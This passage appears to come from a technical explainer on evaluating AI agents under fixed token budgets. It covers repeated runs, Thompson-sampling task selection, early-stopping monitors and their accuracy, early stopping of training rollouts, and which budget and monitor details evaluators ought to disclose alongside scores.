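Repeated runs also measure how consistently an agent solves the same task, which a single run can't. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt with one scaffold. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent in all five.

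A fixed budget can pay for longer runs or for more repeats. Suppose 30 per cent of runs on a task succeed within 25 million tokens and 40 per cent within 50 million. Two independent short runs then have a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, which is better than one long run. But on AISI's 20-hour network attack, where no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens, any number of 25-million-token runs would fail. Long runs are therefore best used on the hardest tasks, and a few of them should be done before any repeats.

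### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Developers sometimes want to solve as many tasks as possible on a fixed budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether developers should choose tasks carefully or stop bad runs early. In their replays, a policy picked a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random, deducted that run's tokens from the budget and received the run's outcome. It repeated this with the remaining unsolved tasks until the budget ran out.

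The main policy for choosing tasks, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task. At each turn it draws one value from every range, divides it by the task's average token use, and attempts the task with the highest result. The initial ranges were based on another model's record on the same tasks. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved an average of 162.0 tasks under this policy, compared with 53.0 when it took the tasks in turn and 172.9 when tasks were chosen using their true success rates. A fixed ranking based on the other model's record did slightly better than Thompson sampling, with 166.6.

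These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could expect on new tasks, because the policies knew in advance how many tokens each task uses on average. The other model's record also has to be relevant. On the SWE-rebench runs, policies that started from an unrelated set of runs solved 46.1 tasks, compared with 52.5 for those that started with no prior information.

On its own, stopping runs early solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. The researchers used their rebuilt version of the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces* to stop runs by Laguna-XS.2 after five turns, with thresholds tuned on separate tasks. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, which could be chance.

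In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, or 0.84 with 10 million. The real monitors tested in the same study scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. A simulated monitor whose errors fell mostly on hard tasks needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and helped only at 25 million.

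The requirement probably falls with a larger budget because a good policy attempts the easy tasks first. Few of those runs fail, so stopping runs early saves little. Once the easy tasks run out, more runs fail and stopping them early saves more.

An evaluator can't copy the winning strategy of skipping hard tasks, because that inflates the score. On the two Django tasks with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, attempting only the easy one would give a score of 90 per cent instead of 50. Difficulty is still useful for deciding how many times to repeat each task. The outcome of an attempt has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), where q is the pass rate. This is 0.5 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.1 for one it solves 99 per cent of the time. If an attempt costs the same on both, the task solved half the time should get five times as many attempts.

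The score stays unbiased if every task gets at least one attempt, each task's average counts equally, and the evaluator fixes the number of attempts before seeing any results. Repeating a task until the agent succeeds would break the last condition and raise the score.

### Full-length runs in training

The same choice arises when predicted outcomes serve as training rewards. Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench, with 16 runs per task in each group. In some versions, the first four runs of every group always ran to completion, regardless of Precog-RM's confidence in its predictions. This guaranteed some true rewards in each group and a steady supply of labelled examples for later predictions. The table shows success rates on separate test tasks after training, averaged over three repetitions. The untrained model solved 20.8 per cent of the test tasks.

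| Confidence needed to stop | Runs always completed | Labelled examples | Computation saved | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 16 of 16 | none | 0% | 35.0% |
| 0.8 | 4 of 16 | from the current training | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 16 | from the current training | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 of 16 | from the current training | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| 0.65 | 0 of 16 | from the current training | 43.0% | 30.8% |
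| 0.8 | 0 of 16 | collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.7 | 0 of 16 | collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The version that best preserved performance completed a quarter of its runs, but it also had a strict threshold, which could also explain the result. The two rows with a threshold of 0.7 and examples from the current training differ only in the forced runs, which reduced savings by ten points without improving the result. This comparison provides no evidence that forced runs help, though a real benefit could easily have gone undetected with three repetitions and standard deviations of 2.8 and 6.1 points.

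The forced runs also don't correct the reward as an audit would. Each counts once instead of being weighted to represent the stopped runs, so they only dilute the errors. In replays at a threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards lowered a group's average by about 0.04, which the researchers considered too small to correct. An error that lowered every reward in a GRPO group equally would also cancel out, but it would still lower a benchmark score.

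### What to disclose

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tight budget. It notes that some organisations now do this, but not consistently. A score from runs that a cap or a monitor may have cut short needs a few more facts with it:

- the cap, its unit, whether the agent knew about it, and how many runs reached it
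- success at several lower budgets, and how much the last doubling added
- the scaffold, including any tool that condenses the agent's history
- how unfinished and broken runs counted towards the score
- the number of tasks and of attempts at each, with the spread between passes
- for a monitor, its threshold, the agents it was trained on, the number of runs it stopped with each prediction, and the score before correction
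- for an audit, the share of stopped runs completed, the errors found in each direction, and the standard error after correction

For the 500-run example, the entry on the monitor and its audit could read: "The monitor stopped 174 runs, 102 as successes and 72 as failures. We ran a random quarter of them to completion and found two false successes and one false failure. The score was 60.8 per cent before correction and 60.0 per cent after, with a standard error of 2.5 points." The standard error is slightly above the expected 2.4 because this audit happened to find three errors, about one more than average.
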